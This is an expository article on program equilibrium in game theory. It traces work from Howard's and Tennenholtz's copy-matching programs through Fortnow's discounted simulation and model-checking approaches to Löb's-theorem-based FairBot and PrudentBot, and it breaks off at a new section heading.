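# Proof-based and simulation-based approaches to program equilibrium

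## What is a program game, and how did the first programs cooperate?

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It applies to program games, in which each player writes a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses a move for its author. Being able to read each other's code can make cooperation stable in games where ordinary analysis predicts none. The earliest programs to achieve this cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. Two later approaches dropped that requirement. In one, a program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. In the other, it runs the opponent's code and copies the result.

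The setting is idealised but not entirely unrealistic. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that lets software decide how much to donate and publishes the source code.

### The game and the game built on top of it

Most of the literature works with the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Two players choose at the same time, and without any binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

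| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, each player in effect either adds 3 to the other's payoff (cooperating) or adds 1 to its own (defecting). Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

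Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) lists three arguments for defecting. The first is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The second is that defection guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while cooperation can yield 0. The third, which Howard considers the strongest, is that defection dominates cooperation, meaning it yields a higher payoff whichever choice the opponent makes. Even if the game is repeated a fixed, known number of times, the players defect in every round in every equilibrium.

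A program game changes what the players choose. Take any ordinary game, the base game. Each player now submits a program that reads the other programs' source code and outputs an action, and the players receive whatever payoffs the base game attaches to those actions. With two players who submit programs p₁ and p₂, player i's payoff is

uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where p₁(p₂) stands for the action that p₁ outputs when it receives the text of p₂. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game: no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

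The definition needs a rule for programs that never produce an answer. Oesterheld allows either admitting only programs that are sure to halt or treating a program that runs forever as if it had output a default action, such as defection. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) uses the first rule, with a small programming language that has no loops, so every program halts.

The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium because neither player can change a DefectBot's action by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium of any base game carries over in the same way if each action is replaced with the program that always plays it. So readable source code can add equilibria, but mutual defection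 remains one. Two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to DefectBot and get a payoff of 4.

### A program that cooperates with its copies

The first program to do better is very short:

```
if the opponent's code is identical to this code:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Howard called this strategy MIRROR, and Oesterheld calls it Cooperate with Copies. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) named it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*.

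A pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

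To make this comparison, a program needs its own text, but it cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Instead, the program stores its instructions a second time as quoted data and checks that the opponent's text consists of those instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Quines, which are programs that print their own source, use the same trick. Howard printed a working 37-line example in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions followed by 18 lines of data that repeat them. Later authors usually give each program access to its own code, and Oesterheld notes that this changes none of the results.

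CliqueBot has several inventors. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard found it independently and learned of McAfee's work only just before his own article went to print. Ariel Rubinstein presented it in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz did so in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits all four with the same program.

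Howard started from a philosophical argument by Anatol Rapoport, who had suggested in the 1960s that two fully rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, so each in effect chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and ought to prefer cooperation. Howard found this argument strange and wanted a model that would show exactly what it assumed. The game theorist Ken Binmore had proposed studying players who have a numerical code for their own program written on their foreheads. Howard used this idea to imagine a tournament in which every program plays every other once and reads its code. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect take part. With Howard's payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 and mutual defection 1, each defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 2 points against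 each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. The model assumes that players can read each other's algorithms, instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational.

### What Tennenholtz added

Credit for the concept is slightly contested. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, say that Howard introduced it and Tennenholtz formalised it, which leaves out McAfee. Tennenholtz named the idea, gave a formal syntax for the admissible programs and linked it to the foundations of computing. John von Neumann had observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. CliqueBot uses both properties, since its instruction is to compare two files.

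Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem about which payoffs programs can sustain. Rubinstein's book contains a result of the same kind, but later papers mostly cite Tennenholtz's version. Stating it requires one more notion. A player's minimax payoff is the most that player can secure when all the others act to hold its payoff down. In symbols, for player i,

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's strategies of uᵢ),

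where the strategies may be random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the harshest thing an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply to that is to defect too, so each player's minimax payoff is 1.

Tennenholtz proved that players can reach a payoff profile in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of their strategies produces it and it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. Results of this form are called folk theorems. The older ones concern repeated games, where players punish a cheat in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but players can still punish a cheat because their programs can read the cheat's source code.

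The proof extends CliqueBot. The players first fix a strategy for each of them, the agreed profile. For each player i they also fix the strategies by which everybody else would hold i down to vᵢ. All of them then submit one and the same program, which works as follows:

1. Go through the other players in order and compare each one's code with this code.
2. At the first mismatch, play this player's part in punishing the author of the mismatched program, and stop.
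3. If all the codes match, play this player's part of the agreed profile.

The programs' texts are identical, but their actions may differ because each program has access to the index of the player who submitted it and looks up that player's part. If everyone submits this program, everyone receives the agreed payoffs. If player i alone submits something different, the other programs detect it and punish i, who then gets at most vᵢ, which is no more than the agreed payoff. Submitting the program is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although two players might still gain by changing their programs together.

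In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives an example of a lopsided equilibrium that the theorem permits. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates 60% of the time. Player 1 then gets 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.8. Player 2 gets 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, an average of 3.4. Both averages exceed 1, so this is an equilibrium. If either player submits a different program in order to cooperate less, the other player's program defects with certainty, which leaves the player who switched with 1 at best.

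A player can get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so neither player can average less than 1 in equilibrium. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, the payoffs in the table average 1 − p + 3q for player 1 and 1 − q + 3p for player 2. Both averages are at least 1 as long as each player cooperates at least a third as often as the other. This rules out an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects, since the cooperator would get 0.

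Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently of one another. This doesn't limit the payoffs they can reach in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because independent mixing already reaches every average of the four outcomes in the table, but it does in some other games. For example, two friends might want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 at the first venue, 1 and 2 at the second, and 0 each if they go to different venues. If they chose the venue by a single coin toss that both can see, they would get 1.5 each on average. Independent programs cannot match this, because two separate coins would sometimes send the friends to different places. Tennenholtz left this kind of shared randomisation for further study.

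The theorem also does not single out one equilibrium. Payoffs of 3 and 3, of 1.8 and 3.4, and of 1 and 1 are all possible in equilibrium, and each requires its own program text. The players therefore have to agree on an outcome and on how to write the programs before they submit anything.

### Two problems

In the same interview, Oesterheld describes how easily this goes wrong. Suppose one player writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These rules mean the same thing, but their texts differ, so both programs defect and the players get 1 each instead of 3. An extra space in the code has the same effect.

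Howard had already noticed this, remarking that inserting a few spaces into his BASIC listing would create a new type of program, and that programs in a mixed population would cooperate only with their own type, however small the differences. LaVictoire and colleagues give another example from the subject's history. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified his in the language of recursion theory, the mathematical theory of what machines can compute. If the two programs had played each other, with a suitable interpreter between them, both would have defected.

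Howard suggested loosening the test by comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ elsewhere and still pass. LaVictoire and colleagues consider giving CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs. Neither change helps much, because the subroutines must still match letter for letter, and the list works only if its author thought of the opponent's program in advance. Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on a text, but it is hard to see how people would if they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for purposes more complicated than a two-by-two game. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice", and that seems right. It lacks robustness, an informal term in this literature for cooperation that does not depend on how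 the source code is worded.

To fix this, a program could copy the opponent's behaviour instead of comparing texts. It would run the opponent's program, with its own code as the opponent's input, and then make the same move. It would cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot, and spaces in the opponent's code would make no difference. An opponent that halts against this program gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so its best reply is to cooperate.

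This approach fails when both players use it. Call their programs A and B. To find out what B does, A runs B on A's code. B starts by running A on B's code, that copy of A starts by running B again, and so on, so no copy ever returns an answer. If the rules count a program that runs forever as defecting, both players defect and get 1 each.

Howard also described this regress, and his tournament rules required an answer within a fixed time. A time limit makes the programs stop, but it does not make them cooperate. Suppose each program simulates the other for a limited number of steps and defects if it has no answer by then. The program with the smaller limit runs out first, because its opponent is also simulating, so it defects. The program with the larger limit either finds this defection and copies it, or runs out of steps and defects anyway. If a program instead cooperates when time runs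 out, an opponent can idle past the limit and defect, for a payoff of 4.

To cooperate, independently written programs therefore need a test that doesn't depend on how their code is worded and that still finishes when both programs run it. LaVictoire and colleagues used mathematical proof, while Oesterheld kept simulation but gave the program a small chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent.

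## How did game theorists try to get past exact copies?

Well before Tennenholtz named program equilibrium, economists asked what players could do with each other's programs. Most of them wanted to know whether a computer program could be a rational player at all, and were not looking for cooperation.

In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore treated players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Before the game, his players exchange numerical codes for programs, called Gödel numbers. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) quotes his reason for wanting such a model. He argued that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently from itself, and should exploit their mistakes. Otherwise it resembles a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that his play would have won if the others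 had played correctly. This is an objection to Rapoport's argument, which works only if the opponent reasons in the same way. Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

### Can a program be rational against every opponent?

Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. In the game between the two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues, the correct choice for each is to go wherever the other goes. Suppose a program R always produces an answer and always chooses correctly. An opponent M can run R on M's own code, wait for the answer and go to the other venue. R always answers, so M does too, and the friends end up in different places. R has therefore chosen wrongly against M, which contradicts the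 assumption.

M is a poor program to submit, since it also harms its own author. But restricting the opponents to sensible programs does not remove the problem, because Anderlini showed that the result also holds when all the machines are economic optimisers.

The argument about the friends relies on R always giving an answer. If the rules instead send anyone whose program runs forever to the first venue, R can run the opponent's program and choose the same venue. When R meets M, both programs run forever, so both friends go to the first venue and R's choice is correct. The rules for programs that never finish therefore partly determine what a program can achieve.

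Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) works out when a program can play rationally, assuming both players know both algorithms. It can do so if the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and the opponent's algorithm is also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma would mean mutual defection. Rational play is also possible for many other combinations of games and opponents, but each needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational for all of them.

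These results rule out a universal rational player, but they allow cooperation between particular programs, because a program equilibrium only requires each program to be a best reply to the one it faces. A similar limit still applies to programs, since no program is the best reply to every opponent, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the texts of two CliqueBots differ by one space, any program fails to match at least one of them and gets at most 1 against it, whereas an exact copy would get 3. Barasz and colleagues ran into related obstacles when they looked for an optimal program among their proof-based ones, and they compare these obstacles to the results of Anderlini and Canning.

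### A wider range of equilibria

Much of the work that followed Tennenholtz's paper tried to extend his folk theorem. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, dropped the ban on loops and admitted every Turing machine. Two programs might then simulate each other forever, so Fortnow made computing time costly. If player i's program answers after tᵢ steps and the two programs output the actions a₁ and a₂, player i receives

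δ^tᵢ · uᵢ(a₁, a₂),

where δ is slightly less than 1. He suggests thinking of it as about 1 − 10⁻¹². Payoffs in the base game are never negative, and a player whose program never answers gets 0. If only one program answers, its author gets the best payoff its action could have earned, with the usual discount. Players pay only for their own program's running time, so a slow opponent costs them nothing. Two programs that run each other endlessly still fail to cooperate under these rules, but their authors now have a reason to submit something else.

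Since programs may now run an opponent's code, Fortnow uses simulation to punish deviations. Each program in his equilibrium first compares the opponent's text with the agreed text. If they differ, it runs the opponent's program to see which action it outputs, then chooses the reply that is worst for the player who wrote it.

This punishment can be harsher than any in Tennenholtz's model. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Either player can win half the time by tossing a fair coin, so each player's minimax payoff is 0.5, and Tennenholtz's theorem allows only an even split. In Fortnow's model, players may pick their programs at random, but the programs themselves are deterministic. An opponent can therefore run a cheat's program, see its move and hold the cheat to 0. This allows an equilibrium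 in which player 1 wins about nine times out of ten, because player 2 would win nothing by cheating.

Fortnow also shows how programs can share a coin toss, which Tennenholtz had left for further study. His technique resembles one from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, which he knew from a 2007 manuscript. In the two friends' case, each player picks 0 or 1 at random and writes the digit into their program. Both programs read both digits and choose the first venue if the digits are equal and the second if they are not, so the friends always meet. Neither can change the odds by choosing their own digit differently, because the other's is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each gets 1.5 on average, minus a tiny deduction for computing time.

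The model produces equilibria in some games that have no Nash equilibrium. In Fortnow's example, Largest Integer, two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 100, and each gets 50 if the numbers are equal. No pair of choices is stable, because a player can always do better by naming a large enough number. In Fortnow's equilibrium, both programs output 1 if the texts are as agreed. Otherwise, a program runs its opponent, adds 1 to the opponent's number and wins. Both players therefore keep to the agreement and get slightly less than 50.

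Discounting payoffs for computation time also eliminates some equilibria. If an agreement gives a player no more than they could secure with a program that answers immediately, the player will submit the faster program. Fortnow's theorem therefore applies only to games in which each player can do better than their payoff under punishment.

Cooperation still depends just as much on wording. Fortnow's programs start by comparing texts, as CliqueBot does, and they punish an opponent whose text differs only by a stray space as they would punish one that tried to cheat.

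Kalai and colleagues left programs out of the model. Each player chooses a commitment device, which specifies an action for every device the opponent might choose. For example, suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can choose among "always cooperate", "always defect" and "match". Match defects against "always defect" and cooperates with "always cooperate" and with another match. If both players choose match, they get 3 each and neither gains by switching. There is no regress, because match is defined as cooperating with another match.

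Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any two-player game, a single commitment game with simple devices has equilibria that reach every feasible payoff profile in which both players get at least their minimax payoffs. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can decline to commit and play the original game. Kalai and colleagues assume that each device identifies the other correctly, so differences in wording cannot upset cooperation. They don't explain how one independently written program could recognise another.

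In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (working paper 2008, published 2012), the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had each player submit a contract written as a formula of arithmetic, which can refer to the Gödel numbers of both players' formulas. One contract can therefore depend on another without containing a copy of it. Fortnow points out that such formulas can express rules that no computer could carry out, such as rules that depend on whether some program ever halts. Peters and Szentes proved folk theorems similar to those of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues, and theirs also cover more than two players. But as van der Hoek and colleagues describe the basic idea, a player cooperates if the opponent's Gödel number is the same as their own, which is CliqueBot's test applied to numbers instead of text.

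Monderer and Tennenholtz addressed a different weakness of the original theorem, which protects an agreement only against a single player changing programs. In *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (circulated in 2006, published in 2009), players may let a mediator choose their actions by a rule that everyone knows in advance. They looked for strong equilibria, in which no group of players can gain by changing strategies together.

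A three-player Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a mediator can help. Suppose each player either cooperates, which adds 3 to the payoff of each of the other two, or defects, which adds 1 to their own. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. The mediator cooperates for everyone if all three players use it, and otherwise defects for those who do. If two players opt out together, the mediator defects for the third. The two then get 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, or 4 and 0 if only one defects. All of these are worse than 6, so the pair has no reason to opt out. The players don't need to compare source code, but they do have to trust the same mediator.

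### Programs that depend on each other's behaviour

Van der Hoek and colleagues took up an objection that Howard had raised against his own program: if two players have the same program, they are in effect the same individual, and nobody is really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. They proposed that a program should look for a certain behaviour in its opponent, given its own behaviour, rather than for identical text.

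A program could cooperate with any program that computes the same function, even if their code differs, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. Van der Hoek and colleagues turned instead to model checking, which engineers use to verify hardware and software. A model checker takes a description of all the states a system can be in and works out whether a given statement is true of the system. The statement might be that an error never occurs or, in a program game, that the opponent cooperates.

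To keep the reasoning manageable, they replaced general programs with small decision trees. Each branch has a guard, a condition on the players' actions that must be true for a player to take that branch. Guards can refer to past, present or future actions, including the player's own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a strategy can be described by one guard, where the player cooperates if it is true and defects if it is false. CooperateBot's guard is always true, and DefectBot's is always false.

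An outcome assigns an action to each player. Van der Hoek and colleagues call an outcome coherent if each player's action agrees with that player's guard. One can find the coherent outcomes by checking each possible outcome against the guards.

A copier cooperates exactly when its opponent cooperates, and a contrarian cooperates exactly when its opponent defects. In the table, Player 1 is a copier in both columns, and Player 2 is a copier in the first column and a contrarian in the second.

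| Outcome | Copier against copier | Copier against contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | Coherent | Player 2 should defect |
| **Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects** | Both should switch | Player 1 should defect |
| **Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates** | Both should switch | Player 1 should cooperate |
| **Both defect** | Coherent | Player 2 should cooperate |

Coherent outcomes are fixed points, meaning that applying the players' rules leaves them unchanged. Two copiers turn the actions (a₁, a₂) into (a₂, a₁), so their fixed points are the two outcomes with equal actions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A copier and a contrarian turn (a₁, a₂) into (a₂, the opposite of a₁). If this rule is applied repeatedly from mutual cooperation, player 2 switches to defection, then player 1 does, then player 2 returns to cooperation, and then player 1 does. This cycle passes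 through all four outcomes, so the pair has no fixed point.

The approach removes the dependence on wording. If one author writes "cooperate if the opponent cooperates" and another writes "cooperate unless the opponent fails to cooperate", the two conditions are true in the same cases, so the coherent outcomes are the same. A copier never cooperates with a defector in a coherent outcome. But these guarantees do not determine whether two copiers cooperate or defect.

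Van der Hoek and colleagues considered a more elaborate guard: cooperate exactly when "if I cooperate, my opponent does too" is true. They report that two players with this guard still have the same two coherent outcomes, but this appears to be a mistake under their own definitions. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. When both players defect, the guard is therefore true and requires each of them to cooperate, so mutual defection is incoherent and only mutual cooperation remains. Against DefectBot, however, the guard is false if the player cooperates and true if the player defects. Either action contradicts the guard, so the strategy has no coherent outcome against DefectBot and is not much use as a replacement for CliqueBot.

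A single Prisoner's Dilemma can have anywhere from zero to four coherent outcomes, depending on the guards. It has four if each player's guard is "I cooperate", because that guard is consistent with either move. A repeated game can have many more. If two players copy each other's current move in every round, they can either both cooperate or both defect each time, so ten rounds have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coherent outcomes.

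Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is fast, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all cases as they grow. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into a group of players. Each variable has a player who freely chooses whether to make it true, and one further player has a guard that is contradictory unless those choices make the whole formula true. Deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true.

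They also found that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, either directly or through other decisions. One can then settle the decisions that depend on nothing, next those that depend only on these, and so on until every player has an action. This condition holds in repeated games if the guards refer only to earlier rounds. For instance, two players who cooperate in the first round and then copy each other's previous move will cooperate throughout. But when the game takes place once and each player's action depends on the other's, each action depends indirectly on itself, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that CliqueBot was meant to solve.

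Barasz and colleagues' main objection was that the approach does not give an algorithm that decides what the players do, because many interesting cases have several fixed points or none. Van der Hoek and colleagues had already defended the approach on this point, arguing that a game may also have several Nash equilibria and that this doesn't discredit the concept of Nash equilibrium.

The comparison is not very convincing. A theory of human players can leave open which equilibrium they reach, because the people will still do something. In a program game, the programs have to determine the actions. If a pair of programs has two outcomes, or none, it has no definite payoffs, so one cannot check whether a pair of copiers is a program equilibrium. Van der Hoek and colleagues acknowledge that coherence doesn't refer to payoffs and comes before any solution concept, but they don't explain how to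 get from coherent outcomes to payoffs.

Their comparison with logic programming, in which a computer derives facts from if-then rules, has the same difficulty. The dominant interpretation of these rules accepts a statement only if something makes it necessary. With two copiers, nothing makes either cooperation or defection necessary, so both actions remain undetermined. Adding the rule that each player must take exactly one action brings back both fixed points.

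Of these proposals, only the model-checking approach was a direct attempt to make cooperation independent of how the players write their programs. The proposals by Fortnow and by Peters and Szentes mainly extended the range of possible equilibria and still tested for matching texts or numbers. Those by Kalai and colleagues and by Monderer and Tennenholtz avoided that test, but their players need to share a set of devices or a mediator. For two independently written copiers to cooperate, something still has to select mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues found that Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, does this if each program cooperates only when it can prove that the other will.

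## How can programs cooperate by proving things about each other?

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, concerns what a formal proof system can prove about itself. It implies that if two programs each look for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one, both will cooperate.

### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, together with rules for deriving further statements. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a computer can check it. Programs, statements and proofs are all texts, and any text can be encoded as a number, so PA can express statements about them. Examples are "program A outputs 'cooperate' when it receives the text of program B" and "there is a proof of P in PA", which logicians write as □P.

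Anyone who trusts PA will accept "if P is provable, then P", or □P → P, for every statement P. PA itself can rarely prove it. Löb's theorem is as follows:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

So PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it also proves. If it proved "if 2 + 2 = 3 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 3", it would also prove 2 + 2 = 3, and would be inconsistent.

Norrish calls the theorem "by far the weirdest result of the course" in *Gödel II*, a set of university lecture slides. *Intuitive cooperation*, an introduction for readers without mathematics, compares it to a watch seller who promises that if he tells you his watches are genuine, then they are. If you ask him whether they are genuine, he will say yes. One reader replied that he could safely promise "if I tell you that 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3", because he would never tell anyone that.

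Peano arithmetic (PA), if consistent, cannot prove that it never proves 2 + 2 = 3. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent PA would prove 2 + 2 = 3. A proof that PA never does so would therefore show that PA is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. For the same reason, PA cannot prove, for any statement, that PA has no proof of it. This limit matters for every program below.

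The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself, constructed with much the same trick that gives CliqueBot access to its own text. Let L be the statement "if L is provable, then P", and assume that PA proves □P → P.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA also proves that L is provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation and PA can reproduce any finite calculation.
2. P follows from L together with "L is provable". So if L is provable, P is provable.
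3. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is L itself. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so PA proves L.
5. Since PA proves L, it also proves that L is provable. By step 3, it proves P.

The assumption enters only at step 3. Without it, the argument stops at "if L is provable, P is provable", which does no harm.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a statement H that is equivalent to "H is provable". It isn't obvious whether H is true. But PA proves □H → H from the way H is built, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves H.

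### From a forum puzzle to a paper

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev turned Henkin's question into a programming puzzle. His post *AI cooperation in practice*, on the web forum LessWrong, describes a program that searches all proofs up to an enormous length. It outputs 1 if it finds a proof that it will output 1, and 0 otherwise. The program is Henkin's statement written as code, and it outputs 1.

In the harder version of the puzzle, two programs each search for a proof that both will give the same output, and output 1 if they find one. The programs may use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. Slepnev thought they would cooperate and offered a tentative proof, warning that he had been studying the subject for four days.

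He later began to write up the result for an academic audience and posted draft sections as *Loebian cooperation version 2*. They define a set of programs by two conditions. Each program must never cooperate with an opponent that defects against it, and there must be a short proof that the program cooperates whenever its move and its opponent's are provably the same. Any two programs in the set then cooperate and form a program equilibrium, even if their code differs. The argument depends on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but the proof of that version is left blank in the posted sections.

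Slepnev never published the draft, which LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012. In April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, held a workshop at which Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea into a general theory. The six wrote up the theory in a long paper (Barasz and colleagues) and a shorter workshop paper (LaVictoire and colleagues). They credit Slepnev with the central result and reproduce his proof. Two of them also wrote a program that works out what any two of their agents do against each other, and used it to check the results.

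MIRI returned to the theorem repeatedly in its work. Its *New report* (2015) presents an introduction by LaVictoire, who explains that the theorem captures the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

### FairBot

The simplest of the six authors' programs is FairBot:

```
if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with this program:
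    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

A real program would have to stop searching for a proof at some point. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this limit by letting programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether PA proves a given statement.

FairBot cannot be exploited as long as everything PA proves is true. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does. No opponent can therefore get more than 3 against FairBot, because an opponent gets 4 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates. If FairBot also cooperates with itself, two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

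Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's code, if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can prove this conditional, written □C → C, from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C, so both FairBots cooperate.

Neither program runs the other, so they avoid the infinite regress of two programs simulating each other. The proof uses only the fact that a successful search leads to cooperation, without tracing the search step by step.

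The short argument treats both players' moves as a single statement, which is possible only because the programs are the same. Barasz and colleagues call this "a tidy logical accident" and give a second proof for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Reason |
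|---|---|
| 1. □B → A, and □A → B | Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does |
| 2. (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Combines the two halves of line 1 |
| 3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 4. □(A and B) → (A and B) | Joins lines 3 and 2 |
| 5. A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

Cooperation between FairBots does not depend on how their programmers wrote them, so a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one written in the language of recursion theory.

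The programs can search for proofs in different systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some common system proves, and Löb's theorem holds for the common one. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so the five-line proof still works. However, the second FairBot is no longer safe from exploitation, because its extra axiom is false and lets it "prove" that some defectors cooperate.

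Slepnev's program instead looks for a proof that both players make the same move. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this is in effect the same as looking for a proof that the opponent cooperates. If PA proves that the moves match, the program cooperates, and PA can prove that it does, so PA also proves that the opponent cooperates. Conversely, suppose PA proves that the opponent cooperates. A proof that the program cooperates would then show that the moves match, which would make the program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program cooperates, and hence that the moves match.

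### Searching for a proof of defection

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) considers a more trusting program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

Two CUPODs defect against each other. To see why, let A and B in the table above stand for "the first program defects" and "the second program defects". Line 1 is still true, because each program defects if there is a proof that the other does. The remaining lines follow as before, and line 5 now states that both programs defect. The argument from Löb's theorem thus shows that both programs take whichever action a successful proof search triggers, whether that is cooperation or defection.

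People find both results hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports that most computer science graduate students guess that two FairBots will defect, even after a few minutes of discussion. Their most common reason is that the proof search would fail much as a simulation does, with each program waiting for the other.

CUPOD is also less safe than FairBot, at least when the proof search is unlimited. FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA can never prove that a statement has no proof. So when CUPOD faces FairBot, it finds no proof that FairBot defects, and cooperates. But CUPOD cooperates only when there is no proof that its opponent defects, so PA cannot prove that CUPOD cooperates either. FairBot therefore defects and gets 4, while CUPOD gets 0.

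### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot therefore gets 3, although it would have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious flaw and looked for a program that would defect against CooperateBot but still cooperate with FairBot and with itself.

They found that it helps to ask how the opponent would treat DefectBot. A CooperateBot would cooperate even then, but a FairBot would not. Their program, PrudentBot, adds this test:

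```
if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with this program
and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up.

The second test needs the stronger system because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that it doesn't also prove the opposite, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove that FairBot finds no proof and defects. *Intuitive cooperation* illustrates this with the narrator's adviser, who cannot vouch for himself and brings in a friend to vouch for him.

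If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against itself, since both programs defect against DefectBot only because a proof is missing.

### Working out a match

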